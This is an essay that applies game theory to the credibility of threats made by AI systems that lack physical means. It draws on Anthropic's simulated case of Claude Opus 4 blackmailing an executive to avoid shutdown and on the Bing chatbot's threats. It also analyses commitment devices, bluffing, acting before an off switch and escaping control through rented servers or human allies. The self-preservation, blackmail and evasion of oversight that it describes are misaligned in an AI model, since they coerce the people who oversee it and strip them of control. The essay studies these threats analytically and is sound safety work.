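# When Are Threats from an AI Without Physical Means Believed?

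## What must a target believe before a threat moves it?

A threat is a statement that the speaker will impose a harm if the target does not comply with a demand, and will not impose it if the target does. The target is the person or organisation that receives the threat. Most of the theory of threats developed from studying states, firms and criminals, all of which can act physically. An AI system that controls no body, robot, weapon or machine can also make a demand and name a harm, and the target has to judge whether the system could and would carry it out.

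*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, contains a clear example of an AI making a threat. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 control of an email account at a fictional company. In the emails, the model found that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock that day. It wrote to him that if he went ahead, his wife and superiors would receive detailed documentation of the affair. The message ended: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." No real person received this email. Anthropic had invented the company and its staff, and had built the scenario so that blackmail looked like the model's only way to avoid being shut down. The four further kinds of misbehaviour that Anthropic described in 2026 also came from simulations.

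If Kyle were real, though, he would know that the AI had read his correspondence and could send email without anyone's approval. It could carry out its threat by sending one more message.

Unlike the email to Kyle, threats from Microsoft's new Bing chatbot reached a real person. In February 2023 Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, got the chatbot to reveal what looked like its confidential instructions, and he published them. He later told it that it was bluffing and could do nothing to him. According to Fox Business' *Microsoft AI chatbot threatens to expose personal info*, it answered "I'm not bluffing" and said it could report his location to the authorities, expose his personal information, and ruin his chances of a job or a degree. Von Hagen did not feel at risk because the tool's capabilities were too limited, he explained in TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users.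 That's No Laughing Matter*. The chatbot's messages are much more menacing than the almost polite email to Kyle, but Kyle has more reason to worry.

### Threats and their neighbours

In a companion demonstration with an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.6, Anthropic published the options the model wrote out before it acted. It could accept its decommissioning, threaten Kyle with exposure, tell his wife, tell every employee, or suggest that they discuss the matter. Telling his wife or the staff would have hurt Kyle without threatening him, because nothing he did afterwards could have changed the outcome. A discussion would have been an attempt to persuade him to think differently about the shutdown. A threat changes what happens to him if he goes through with the shutdown, but not his opinion of it.

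The email that this model sent was a borderline threat. It mentioned Kyle's personal considerations and the next seven minutes, but never the affair outright. It still works as a threat if Kyle can reconstruct the demand and the harm. However, if a threat is too vague for the target to tell what he must do, he can't avoid the harm by complying.

Warnings are harder to separate from threats. The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished them by the speaker's incentives. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), he describes a threat as announcing something that the speaker "would manifestly prefer not to do" if the occasion arose. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat. An AI that truthfully tells an administrator that tonight's payroll run will fail without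 it is also giving a warning. The target often cannot see the speaker's incentives, so it is safer to use "threat" a little more broadly than Schelling did and treat the incentive to carry it out as something the target must estimate. Schelling also noted that even a truthful warning, like a threat, may fail to convince.

Every threat includes a promise, a commitment the target welcomes, that the harm will not come if he complies. In one of Schelling's illustrative games, the target gets 5 if he defies the threatener and goes unpunished, and 1 if he defies and is punished. If he yields, he gets 4 if the threatener holds back and 0 if the threatener punishes him anyway. The threatener gets one unit less by holding back, so he is tempted to punish the target anyway. Even if the target is certain he will be punished for defying, he will defy unless he believes the promise, because he expects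 1 from defying and 0 from yielding. If he believes it, he expects 4 from yielding and gives in.

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions that make extortion feasible, points out that threats and offers of trade have the same payoff structure, since both parties do better with a deal than with the worst case. The difference lies in the default, meaning what the speaker would have done if it had simply pursued its own ends. An AI that offers to finish a project early in exchange for another month of operation is proposing a trade, whereas Kyle's AI threatens to make him worse off than if it had never written. The essay concedes that the default is sometimes unclear. It is hard to identify, for example, when an AI says it will stop working unless it gets its way.

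### Three beliefs

Credibility is the degree to which the target believes that refusing will bring the harm. It has two components. Capability is whether the threatener can cause the harm, and willingness is whether it would do so after a refusal, when that may gain it nothing. A threat is a bluff if the threatener lacks either one. A target calls the bluff by refusing and finding out whether the harm follows.

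Willingness is whether the threatener would carry out the threat after the target refuses, which is different from whether it was sincere when it made the threat. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that some nations bluff, while others threaten in earnest and change their minds when the time comes. An AI could likewise "mean" its threat, in whatever sense that applies to it, and still not act once the deadline passes. A threatener may remove or penalise its own option of backing down in advance, which strategists call commitment, but the target must believe that it has done so.

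The third belief is assurance, the target's belief that yielding will prevent the harm. It is easy to overlook because people who discuss threats tend to focus on toughness. In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2018) writes that the deterrent value of a threat is proportional to the probability of punishment after defiance minus the probability of punishment after good behaviour. If the two are equal, the threat does nothing, even if both are very high. A state therefore needs its adversaries to believe in both its resolve and its restraint. Myerson adds that weak states usually have trouble convincing adversaries of their resolve, since fighting is dangerous for them, while powerful states usually have trouble convincing adversaries of their restraint.

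The same division plausibly holds for AI systems. A chatbot in a browser window has trouble showing that it can carry out a threat. An AI with complete power over its target could easily show this, but the target might then wonder why it would stop at one demand.

Kyle already worries that giving in won't end the threat, because the AI can't give back a secret. If he cancels the wipe, the AI will still have the emails and will have more time to use them.

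### The decision rule

Let *H* be the harm, *C* the cost of yielding, *q* the chance of harm after refusal and *r* the chance of harm after yielding. A target who refuses expects to lose *q* × *H*. A target who yields loses *C* for certain and still expects to lose *r* × *H*. Yielding is the smaller loss when *q* × *H* is greater than *C* + *r* × *H*, which rearranges to:

**yield if (*q* − *r*) × *H* > *C***

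The chance *q* measures the threat's credibility. It equals *m* × *w*, where *m* is the chance that the AI has the means and *w* is the chance that it uses them if the target refuses. A lower *r* means stronger assurance. All of these are the target's estimates, so *m* is low when the AI has formidable means that the target knows nothing about.

Suppose the threatened harm is a loss of 100 to the target and yielding is a loss of 20. An AI with the means has an even chance of acting if the target refuses, and there is a one-in-twenty chance that the AI does harm even if the target yields (*r* = 0.05). If the target thinks it 30 per cent likely that the AI has the means (*m* = 0.3), the chance of harm after refusing, *q*, is 0.15. Yielding lowers that chance by 0.10, which saves an expected 10 but loses 20, so the target refuses. At *m* = 0.9, *q* is 0.45, yielding saves an expected 40, and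 the target gives in. The target's choice changes at *m* = 0.5.

| Case | *m* | *w* | *q* | *r* | (*q* − *r*) × 100 | Target (*C* = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means doubtful | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 10 | refuses |
| Means likely | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 40 | yields |
| Means likely, little willingness | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 13 | refuses |
| Means likely, little assurance | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 15 | refuses |

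The last two rows matter when an AI has just demonstrated an alarming skill. The demonstration raises *m* but may still leave the target unmoved, because the target doubts that the AI would carry out the threat or that complying would help.

The example makes two simplifications. It holds *r* fixed while *m* changes, even though an AI without the means could not hurt the target after payment either. It also assumes that the target weighs losses by their average, which a frightened person at ten to five may not do.

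Yielding makes sense when the difference between *q* and *r* is at least *C*/*H*. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and has a button that would destroy all of his $10,000 at a cost to her of $500. Bob should pay once the difference exceeds 0.1, a low threshold. But according to the essay, giving in can cost far more than the sum demanded, because other people learn that Bob pays. If he expects two more demands of the same size, *C* is $3,000 and the threshold rises to 0.3. A company that runs thousands of copies of the same AI model could lose a lot of money if it became known for yielding to one of them.

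A threatener can also try to lower the threshold by naming a larger harm, and an AI can write "everyone you know" as easily as "your wife". With *C* still at 20 and *H* at 10,000, a difference of two in a thousand between *q* and *r* would be enough. Schelling held that no threat is too large as such, since a successful threat never needs carrying out, and that size weakens a threat only by making it harder to believe. This is a problem for an AI with nothing to show, because the target's estimate of *m* ought to fall as the claims grow. If the target has no evidence about what the AI can do, it also has no reason to think that obeying would make the harm less likely. Then *q* and *r* shrink towards the same small number, and even a vast harm multiplied by the tiny difference between them may not move the target.

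### What "no physical means" leaves open

Physical means are bodies, robots, weapons or machinery that the AI itself controls. An AI without them cannot hit anyone or cut a cable, but it may still hold information, have access to computer systems, control money or know people who will act for it. The harm it threatens need not be physical either. These resources vary widely between AIs, depending on their connections.

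The least capable system can only send text to one reader. Unaided, it can harm a reader who relies on it by upsetting them, lying, giving bad advice, or refusing or spoiling the work they asked for, but it cannot communicate with anyone else. Every harm that the Bing chatbot named to von Hagen required a second recipient: the authorities, the public, an employer or a university. The chatbot could search the web, which is how such a system can recite facts about its target, but searching let it only read about people, not write to them. The facts were also already public, so exposing them would have done little. Both *m* and *H* were therefore small.

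An AI that can send information over the internet as well as read it, as Kyle's AI can, is in a different position. It can disclose a secret to anyone who would be interested. It can delete or alter files it has permission to change, and if it is skilled enough, it may get into systems it has no permission to use. It can do all this without a human helper. The resulting harms are to reputation, data and the running of services, which are the harms that matter to many targets.

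An AI can do more if it has money and accounts. *Memetic Judo #2*, an essay on what a bodiless AI could do, points out that purchases can usually be made online and often require no physical presence or reliable proof of one. An AI with its own funds could hire people, and it could rent servers that its developer does not control, which would make it harder to switch off. Without help, though, it can still act only through money and information, for example by misusing the money in its charge or cutting off a payment that somebody depends on. To break a window, it needs either a human ally, meaning a person who acts for the AI because of belief, payment, pressure or deception, or control of somebody else's machines, which would give it physical means.

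So *m* depends on both the AI and the harm it threatens. The AI in Kyle's inbox could almost certainly have leaked the affair. If it had threatened to burn down his house, Kyle could have put *m* close to zero, unless he had some sign that it had found someone to set the fire.

### Does a body matter?

People who work on the risks of advanced AI have argued about this for years, usually while asking whether software could overpower humanity.

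Sceptics doubt these threats for two reasons. A system without a robot body has few ways to affect the real world, so it cannot enforce its demands. It also runs on servers and electricity that people maintain, so it would have little reason to turn on them, and they could switch it off if it did. In the decision rule, the lack of a body lowers *m*, dependence lowers *w*, and the off switch lowers both. How long the dependence will last is disputed. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* presents a debate between Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI could keep itself growing if every human died. Cotra considers this nearly imminent, while Lee believes it may never happen. If Lee is right, an AI that carried out a threat to bring down the economy would endanger its own power supply. This objection is weaker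 for smaller threats, such as leaking an affair, which the AI could carry out without that risk.

On the other side, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined in *Superintelligence* an AI with "cognitive superpowers", such as hacking, manipulating people and rapidly creating wealth for itself or its human allies. Holden Karnofsky summarises that picture in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, but argues that AI could be dangerous without such powers. On the estimates he uses, whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet attacking civilisation using only the Internet. Karnofsky grants that humans' ability to switch off servers would make things harder for such AIs, but he doesn't find this very reassuring,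 since human allies could rent property and servers for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory, and that people who believe AIs are stuck in a box lack imagination.

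*Memetic Judo #2* answers the sceptic by arguing that if an AI could not change the world without a body, neither could a dictator, who does not invade other countries on his own. This is a good answer to the claim that influence requires physical strength, but a weaker one to the question of why a target would believe an AI's threat. Subordinates follow a dictator's orders because each expects the others to obey, and an AI sending its first threat has no such organisation behind it. The argument on Cold Takes, which lists blackmail and other threats among the ways AIs might recruit allies, has a related gap. Because a threat needs backing before it can recruit anyone, an AI would have to gain its first ally through payment, deception, sincere promises or leverage it already holds.

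Karnofsky also assumes a large population of AIs that coordinate against humanity. His conclusion is hard to resist given that premise, but someone who receives a threatening email cannot use it to judge whether the sender has any allies. The sceptics also go wrong, because showing that a bodiless AI cannot conquer the world does not show that it cannot frighten Kyle. To frighten him, it needs only a harm that is large compared with its demand and a means of inflicting it.

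Whether an off switch helps the target depends largely on timing. If Kyle can cut off the AI's email access before it sends anything, *m* drops sharply and he doesn't have to yield or gamble. If the AI can send first, or has set the message to go out automatically, the switch comes too late to protect him, but it can still serve as a counterthreat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives Bob a button of his own that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money. If he is sure to press it in reply, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. The prospect of deletion could similarly restrain an AI that otherwise expects to keep running and acts to do so. Kyle's AI was due to be deleted at five whatever it did, so he had very little to threaten it with.

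An AI's lack of physical means may also be temporary, since it depends on what people have connected the AI to. *Robot-Use Agents*, a 2026 essay, predicts many tests of language models as robot controllers in 2026 and reports that older objections, such as slow responses and poor spatial reasoning, are starting to weaken.

A threat depends on what its author can still do, whereas an argument for keeping the AI running would be just as good if the AI vanished after making it. A threat therefore needs leverage, something the threatener already holds that can hurt the target, such as a secret or access to the target's systems. If the threatener has no leverage, it must appear to have some, because the target acts on its own estimate of *m* and cannot inspect the sender. TIME reported that the Bing chatbot told a journalist, without offering evidence, that it had spied on Microsoft employees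 through their webcams. A reader who believed this would have had as much reason to be afraid as if it were true.

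## Would the AI carry out the threat after being refused?

Suppose the target is sure that the AI has the means to carry out its threat, as Kyle is about the AI in his inbox. Then *m* is 1, and *q*, the chance of harm after refusal, equals *w*, the chance that the AI acts. With the earlier figures (a harm of 100, a loss of 20 from yielding, and a one-in-twenty chance of harm even if he yields), Kyle should yield if *w* is above 0.25. The AI therefore only has to convince him that there is more than a one-in-four chance it will carry out the threat after he refuses, when doing so may no longer help it.

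### Reasoning backwards

Game theorists analyze this problem by starting with the last decision. In a simple two-step game, the target first yields or refuses. If he refuses, the AI either punishes him or does nothing. Suppose a concession is worth 20 to the AI and punishing him leaves it 5 worse off, perhaps because people respond by restricting what it can do.

| What happens | Result for the AI | Result for the target |
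|---|---|---|
| Target yields | +20 | −20 |
| Target refuses, AI punishes | −5 | −100 |
| Target refuses, AI does nothing | 0 | 0 |

At the second step, the AI would get −5 from carrying out the threat and 0 from doing nothing, so it does nothing. The target can work this out in advance, so he expects 0 from refusing and −20 from yielding, and he refuses.

The game also has a less sensible solution, in which the AI plans to punish any refusal and the target yields. Neither side could do better by changing its plan alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. The AI loses nothing by planning to punish, because the target yields and the AI never has to do it. To exclude such cases, game theorists require *subgame perfection*, which means that each player's plan must be the best one available from every point in the game onwards, including points that the players don't expect to reach. The plan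 to punish doesn't meet this requirement, because punishing is not the AI's best choice once the target has refused. A rational target therefore ignores the threat.

Shavell and Spier's *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (2002) reaches the same result for threats that the threatener can carry out only once. If carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off, they can't extract anything by making it.

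All this assumes that the AI would lose something by carrying out the punishment, and the loss may be tiny. Sending an email takes almost no effort, and a system due for deletion at five has little to lose by making people angry. If it would lose nothing, it has no reason either to punish or to hold back, and Kyle can't predict what it will do by reasoning backwards. If disclosure would help the AI, for instance by discrediting the executive before he can go through with the shutdown, the message is closer to what Schelling called a warning. Kyle should therefore consider what the AI would gain from disclosure at one minute to five.

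The AI may also not choose by comparing payoffs, as the ideal reasoner in subgame perfection does. Language models learn from human writing, which contains many examples of blackmailers who carry out their threats, and training could leave a model with a tendency to do the same, whether or not it gains by it.

### Giving up the way out

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, noticed that someone with no incentive to carry out a threat may still have an incentive to bind himself to it, because he gains from making the threat, not from carrying it out. His example of binding is a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but makes an enforceable bet that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A seller who sees the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house. In the game above, punishing leaves the AI at −5, so it would need to lose more than 5 by backing down. If it had staked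 something worth 10, backing down would leave it at −10, so it would punish, and a target who knew this would yield.

Schelling himself points out that the seller can defeat the bet by paying the third party to release the buyer. An AI's developer can similarly undo its commitments by retraining it, changing its instructions or restoring an earlier version. If the developer is the target of the threat, he can do this without anybody's permission, whereas a human blackmailer's victim has no such power over the blackmailer's resolve.

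A more drastic remedy is for the threatener to destroy its own line of retreat. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight if the enemy advances, and the enemy must plan accordingly. Schelling warns that announcing there is no way back is not enough, because opponents expect a threatener to reconsider and find a way to give them what his children called "one more chance".

Software seems well suited to carrying out a threat after a refusal, since a program can respond to a condition without anyone deciding again. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict involving advanced AI, Leskelä treats simple automatic devices as a good fit for destructive threats. Her precedent is the Soviet Union's presumed nuclear retaliation system, which sensors alone could trigger.

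It is harder to see how the target could observe such a device. An AI can write "I can no longer stop this" whether or not it is true, so the target would want to examine the device before believing the claim. But letting him examine it might show him how to disable it. An army that has burned its bridge, by contrast, can safely let the enemy inspect the ruins. Leskelä adds that even when a device is in plain view, the intelligent agent who built it is still there and may have arranged a way out of the commitment. The Soviet planners barely mentioned their system to outsiders, and a device can't deter people who don't know about it.

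Automatic devices also go off by mistake. Unforeseen conditions such as unusual weather have brought nuclear forces close to launching. A fixed rule could likewise misfire if Kyle postponed the wipe by a week, or if he cancelled it and a colleague rescheduled it. Each such possibility raises *r*, the chance of harm after yielding, and so weakens Kyle's reason to yield.

Inspecting the AI may not tell the target whether it would carry out the threat. Early writers on AI safety often imagined AIs proving their intentions to one another by sharing source code. Leskelä doubts that this would work for systems like today's, which are produced by large-scale training and may stay as opaque as human brains. Even an AI that made itself readable could have changed something in its surroundings before the inspection.

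Unlike the victim of a human blackmailer, a developer can run the same model through the same situation many times and count how often it carries out the threat. That would give a direct estimate of *w*, but the estimate would be misleading if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A target without access to the model can't do this.

### Delegates, character and chance

A threatener can also delegate the decision to someone more likely to carry out the threat. Schelling observes that an insurance company threatens a lawsuit more convincingly than a driver does, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents. He also imagines an agent who is paid to carry out threats and suffers none of the other consequences. An AI could delegate to a simple program, another AI or a person, though a person may back out for their own reasons. Delegating to a copy of the same model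 would gain the AI little unless the copy had different instructions, because the copy would face the same choice with the same dispositions. The target also has only the AI's word that a delegate exists.

Some people need no device to make their threats believable because others think they are capable of anything. Schelling retells an episode from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* in which a chemist carrying explosives walks past the London police unharmed. The police believe he would blow himself up along with anyone who seized him, and he credits his safety to that belief and not to the explosives. In an earlier essay, Schelling describes a man on a porch who threatens to stab himself unless he gets $10. The man is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

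Bloodshot eyes make an angry person's threat more believable because they are hard to fake. A chatbot can write a furious message as easily as a calm one, so the fury of the Bing chatbot's messages was poor evidence that it would carry out its threats. A record of what the same model did after earlier refusals would be much better evidence.

Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, analyse the kind of threat that a chapter title in *The Strategy of Conflict* calls "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance". The threatener takes a visible step that might bring about the disaster, and they compare this to shooting over someone's head. Suppose the disaster would mean a loss of 100 for him. Few people would believe that he would choose it outright. But a step that carries a one per cent risk of it means an average loss of only 1, and he may well accept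 that to keep payments coming. Schwarz and Sonin show that a blackmailer who can take such steps may extract a stream of payments even when the disaster would hurt both sides.

An AI could do the same with harms that come in degrees, such as interruptions to a service. The target sees each step, so he doesn't have to take the AI's willingness on trust. But each step also warns the people who can cut off the AI's access. Schwarz and Sonin add in a footnote that if the blackmailer can inflict the harm only once, or a fixed number of times, he again gets nothing in a subgame perfect equilibrium. The threat to tell Kyle's wife about the affair is of this kind, since she can learn of it only once.

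Leskelä tentatively concludes that AIs will find it easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion. Proving a commitment usually takes work on both sides, and the target of a threat does not want to help. She notes that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract binding him to kill his hostages. This argument is persuasive if the AI foresees that the target won't help and therefore never commits. If the AI has already committed, the target gains nothing by refusing to look at the proof. Schelling made the same point about timing, noting that being out of town when the threat arrives does not help if the threatener is already committed.

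Leskelä also writes mainly about AIs that bargain with one another. She largely sets aside commitments to humans and reports no experiments, so her survey doesn't establish whether a person could verify an AI's commitment or whether a frightened person would wait for proof.

### A reputation for following through

An AI that expects to make more threats has another reason to punish a refusal, to impress the next target. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, found that strict logic undermines even this reason. His example is a chain store that faces a series of local competitors, but the argument applies equally well to an AI that threatens ten targets in turn, each of whom knows what happened to the earlier ones. When the tenth refuses, there is nobody left to impress, so the AI will not accept a loss of 5 to punish him. He knows this and refuses. Punishing the ninth target therefore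 can't influence the tenth, so the ninth refuses too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier target, back to the first. Selten found this disagreement between plausible behaviour and theory disturbing, and thought that an explanation would have to allow for people's limited rationality.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found a different solution. In their model, targets think there is a small chance that the threatener likes punishing people for its own sake. A threatener that doesn't can then profit by acting as if it does. A target yields if that chance is greater than (*C*/*H*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *C* is the cost of yielding, *H* is the harm, and *n* is the number of targets left, including the current one.

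With *C* at 20 and *H* at 100, the last target yields only if he thinks the chance that the AI enjoys punishing is above 0.2. The threshold is 0.04 for the second-last target and 0.008 for the third-last. If everyone starts out thinking the chance is 0.01, the first eight of ten targets yield and the AI never has to punish them. Only the last two have reason to resist. But if the AI leaves a single refusal unpunished, later targets conclude that it doesn't enjoy punishing, and they all refuse.

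Opacity makes it hard for an AI to prove a commitment, but it also makes the AI's threats more believable, because nobody can rule out that training gave it some odd inclination to punish. In Kreps and Wilson's model, even a slight chance of such an inclination can make a threat credible. The model also assumes that a target who yields is safe, which is generous for blackmail, since the blackmailer can return with new demands.

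Dal Bó applies the same reasoning to a corrupt judge, who can gain by building a reputation for giving defendants harsher sentences than they deserve when they don't bribe her.

A rough condition captures most of this. Let *K* be the cost of punishing, *n* the number of later targets, *d* the rise in each one's chance of yielding, and *V* the value of a concession. Punishing pays if:

***K* < *n* × *d* × *V***

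With *K* = 5, *n* = 10, *d* = 0.1 and *V* = 20, the right-hand side is 20, which is more than *K*, so the AI gains by punishing. An AI about to shut down permanently has no later targets, so *n* and the right-hand side are both 0, and it would lose 5 by punishing and gain nothing.

| Situation | *n* | *d* | *n* × *d* × 20 | Does punishing pay at *K* = 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten later targets hear of it | 10 | 0.1 | 20 | yes |
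| Two later targets hear of it | 2 | 0.1 | 4 | no |
| Ten later targets, none of whom hears | 10 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Shutdown is imminent | 0 | – | 0 | no |
| Shutdown is imminent, but 500 copies each have one later target | 500 | 0.001 | 10 | yes, if the AI values what the copies gain |

The third row is a serious problem for blackmailers. Schelling notes that staking a reputation requires publicity for both the original demand and the outcome, but blackmail is private by nature. If Kyle's affair came out, his colleagues wouldn't know that he had refused a demand, and he might not want to tell them. The AI could announce the demand, but that would alert everyone with the power to restrict the AI. *K* would then rise, and *n* might fall to zero if the developer withdrew the model.

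*Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that carrying out a threat makes later ones more credible but may also make other people less cooperative. For example, a company that reads about a leak by an AI may stop giving AIs access to its email.

The calculation changes when the AI has copies, as the last row shows. One developer may run a model as thousands of separate copies, and people are likely to judge all of them by what one does. A copy facing deletion at five could punish Kyle for the benefit of the others, but only if it cares what happens to them and later targets regard all the copies as the same agent. A shared reputation is also easy to damage. If one copy in fifty lets a refusal pass, threats from the other forty-nine become less believable. The developer can also release a new version under a new name whenever it likes.

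The target may also have a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson study a second game, similar to a price war, in which each side is unsure of the other's motives. Both may keep fighting to make the other give way first, even when each will almost certainly lose in the short run by doing so. A company and a widely used model could get into a similar contest, in which the AI would gain nothing from the target by harming it.

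### A secret can be spent only once

Carrying out a blackmail threat destroys the blackmailer's leverage, which usually isn't true of threats of violence. An attacker who breaks a window can come back and break another, but once the AI has told Kyle's wife about the affair, it has nothing left to threaten him with. If Kyle gives in, the AI can still threaten him again, as he already fears, and he couldn't check whether it had kept a promise to delete the emails.

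Shavell and Spier analyze threats that the threatener would benefit from carrying out. If the game has a known last round, the blackmailer will disclose the secret in that round whatever the victim has paid, so the victim has no reason to make the last payment. Without that payment to expect, the blackmailer has no reason to wait in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the victim pays nothing and the blackmailer discloses the secret. If there is no last round, the victim may keep paying indefinitely, because the blackmailer stays silent to get the next payment.

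In *Money Or Reputation* (Leppämäki, 2025), the blackmailer likewise can't commit to not coming back for more. Leppämäki still finds an equilibrium in which blackmail succeeds, because the blackmailer receives a premium for staying silent instead of taking the money and revealing the information anyway. A victim who wants silence should thus avoid handing over everything at once. Schwarz and Sonin reach a similar conclusion about states, and mention medieval cities that paid stronger neighbours yearly contributions for peace.

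Kyle's AI is asking to be kept running, which Kyle can grant only one day at a time. The prospect of another day gives the AI a reason to keep quiet, so its promise of silence is more believable than if it had asked for a single payment. But Kyle is safe only while the AI expects to continue. Companies replace their models, and once the AI learns of a firm retirement date, it has less reason to keep quiet.

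The form of the demand matters too. Schelling separates deterrence, which aims to stop someone from acting, from compellence, which aims to make them act. "Don't schedule a shutdown" is deterrence, and each week without incident is more evidence that the AI leaves people alone when they comply. "Cancel the 5pm wipe" is compellence, so Kyle has to act before he has seen any evidence that the AI will keep its side. Schelling remarks in passing that ordinary blackmailers find assurances troublesome for this reason. They can't easily solve the problem by giving up their leverage, he explains, because when compliance takes time, the target can comply today and stop tomorrow unless the threatener has a hostage, a pledge or a threat he can repeat. If the AI destroyed the emails after Kyle cancelled the wipe, he could reschedule it for 6pm.

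### Threatening the person with the switch

If an AI demands that people leave it running, they refuse by switching it off, and it can no longer act. A kidnapper, by contrast, can still harm the hostage after the family refuses to pay. The AI's threat is therefore credible only if it can act before it loses its access, as Kyle's announced deadline allows, or if the harm no longer depends on the AI being on.

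When a harm no longer depends on the AI to carry it out, every choice of who can call it off has a drawback. If only the running AI can, a power cut or an unrelated fault would hurt a target who had done everything it asked. If the target can, he has no need to comply. If an outside party can, the target might persuade or pay them, as with the house buyer's bet. For the threat to work, the AI must also tell the target about the harm in advance, which gives him reason to look for it before he switches the AI off.

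According to Schelling, the best defence is to carry out the act that the threat is meant to prevent before the threat arrives. If that isn't possible, the target can make itself unable to give in. He mentions trucks with signs stating that the driver does not control the alarm and lock, and police officers who write a car's number on an unerasable ticket before they speak to the driver. A company could make sure that no single executive can cancel a shutdown, so that the AI would gain nothing by threatening Kyle. But this protects him only if the AI knows about it. An AI that wrongly thinks he is in charge may threaten him anyway, and he would be unable to comply.

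## When does a bluff pay, and when is it called?

Kyle knew that the AI in his inbox could send one more email, but most targets will probably have to guess what an AI can do to them, as Marvin von Hagen did with the Bing chatbot. An AI that has copied a company's files and one that only claims to have copied them can send the same message, so the target has to estimate what share of the AIs that would send it could carry out the threat. That share depends partly on how often AIs without the means bluff, which in turn depends on how often targets give in.

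### A game with bluffers

Game theorists study such problems with signalling games, in which one player knows something that the other can only infer from the first player's actions. Suppose that a share *m* of the AIs that might threaten the target can cause a harm *H*, and will cause it if he refuses. The rest can do nothing to him. Each AI knows whether it can carry out its threat, but the target doesn't.

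1. The AI either threatens the target or keeps quiet. If it keeps quiet, nobody gains or loses anything.
2. A target who receives a threat yields or refuses. Yielding costs him *C* and gives the AI *V*.
3. If he refuses, a capable AI harms him and he loses *H*. A bluffer does nothing to him, but it loses *L*, because people now know that it made a threat and may expose it, shut it down or retrain it. A capable AI loses *K*, the cost of punishing, which is no larger than *L*.

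If every AI threatens, receiving a threat doesn't change the target's estimate, *m*, of the chance that the sender is capable. He expects to lose *m* × *H* by refusing and *C* by yielding, so he yields if *m* is at least *C*/*H*. Every AI, capable or not, then gets *V* by threatening and has no reason to stop. If *H* is 100 and *C* is 40, this happens when at least four in ten AIs are capable.

If *m* is lower, the bluffers can't all threaten, because the target would refuse and each would lose *L*. They can't all keep quiet either. Every threat would then be genuine, the target would always yield, and any bluffer could gain *V* by sending one. So bluffers must threaten some of the time, with a probability *b* that leaves the target indifferent between yielding and refusing. The share of threats that are genuine is *m*/(*m* + (1 − *m*)*b*), and he is indifferent when this equals *C*/*H*.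 Solving for *b* gives:

***b* = *m*(*H* − *C*) / ((1 − *m*)*C*)**

The target must also yield just often enough to leave bluffers indifferent between threatening and keeping quiet. If he yields with probability *y*, a bluffer gains *y* × *V* and loses (1 − *y*) × *L* on average. These are equal when:

***y* = *L* / (*V* + *L*)**

An AI that can carry out its threat gains as much as a bluffer if the target yields and loses no more if the target refuses, so it can always threaten.

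Suppose *m* is 0.1, *V* is 30 and *L* is 10. Out of 100 AIs, ten are capable and all ten threaten. The formula gives *b* = 1/6, so 15 of the other 90 bluff. Ten of the 25 threats are genuine, so a target who receives one believes it is genuine with probability 0.4. He yields a quarter of the time. The same proportions arise without anyone randomizing if one in six of the incapable AIs is inclined to bluff and one in four targets gives in.

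| Share capable (*m*) | Genuine threats per 100 AIs | Bluffs per 100 AIs | Belief after a threat | Chance that the target yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 15 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 30 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 45 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 1 |

Below the threshold, there are one and a half bluffers for every capable AI. Doubling the number of capable AIs therefore doubles the number of bluffs and makes threats no more believable. Above the threshold, the target gives in to every threat. Real targets differ in what they stand to lose, so the change would be more gradual.

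Below the threshold, the bluffers gain nothing on average, but they leave both the target and the capable AIs worse off. If only the ten capable AIs sent threats, the target would always yield to them and lose an average of 4 per AI he faced. With the bluffers, he loses an average of 10. A capable AI with *K* at 5 would get 30 from each threat without bluffers, but gets 3.75 with them.

### A threatener with nothing to lose

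According to the formula for *y*, the target yields less often when the bluffer loses less from a failed bluff. With *V* still at 30, he yields three-quarters of the time if *L* is 90, a quarter of the time if it is 10, about 3 per cent of the time if it is 1, and never if it is zero.

When the target doubts that the AI can act, the risk of exposure keeps most bluffers quiet. If they risk nothing, they can all threaten as freely as the capable AIs do, and after a threat, the target's belief that the AI can act may be only 0.1, where he started, instead of 0.4. People usually find an opponent with nothing to lose especially frightening, and they are right if they know, as Kyle does, that it can act, since nothing then holds it back.

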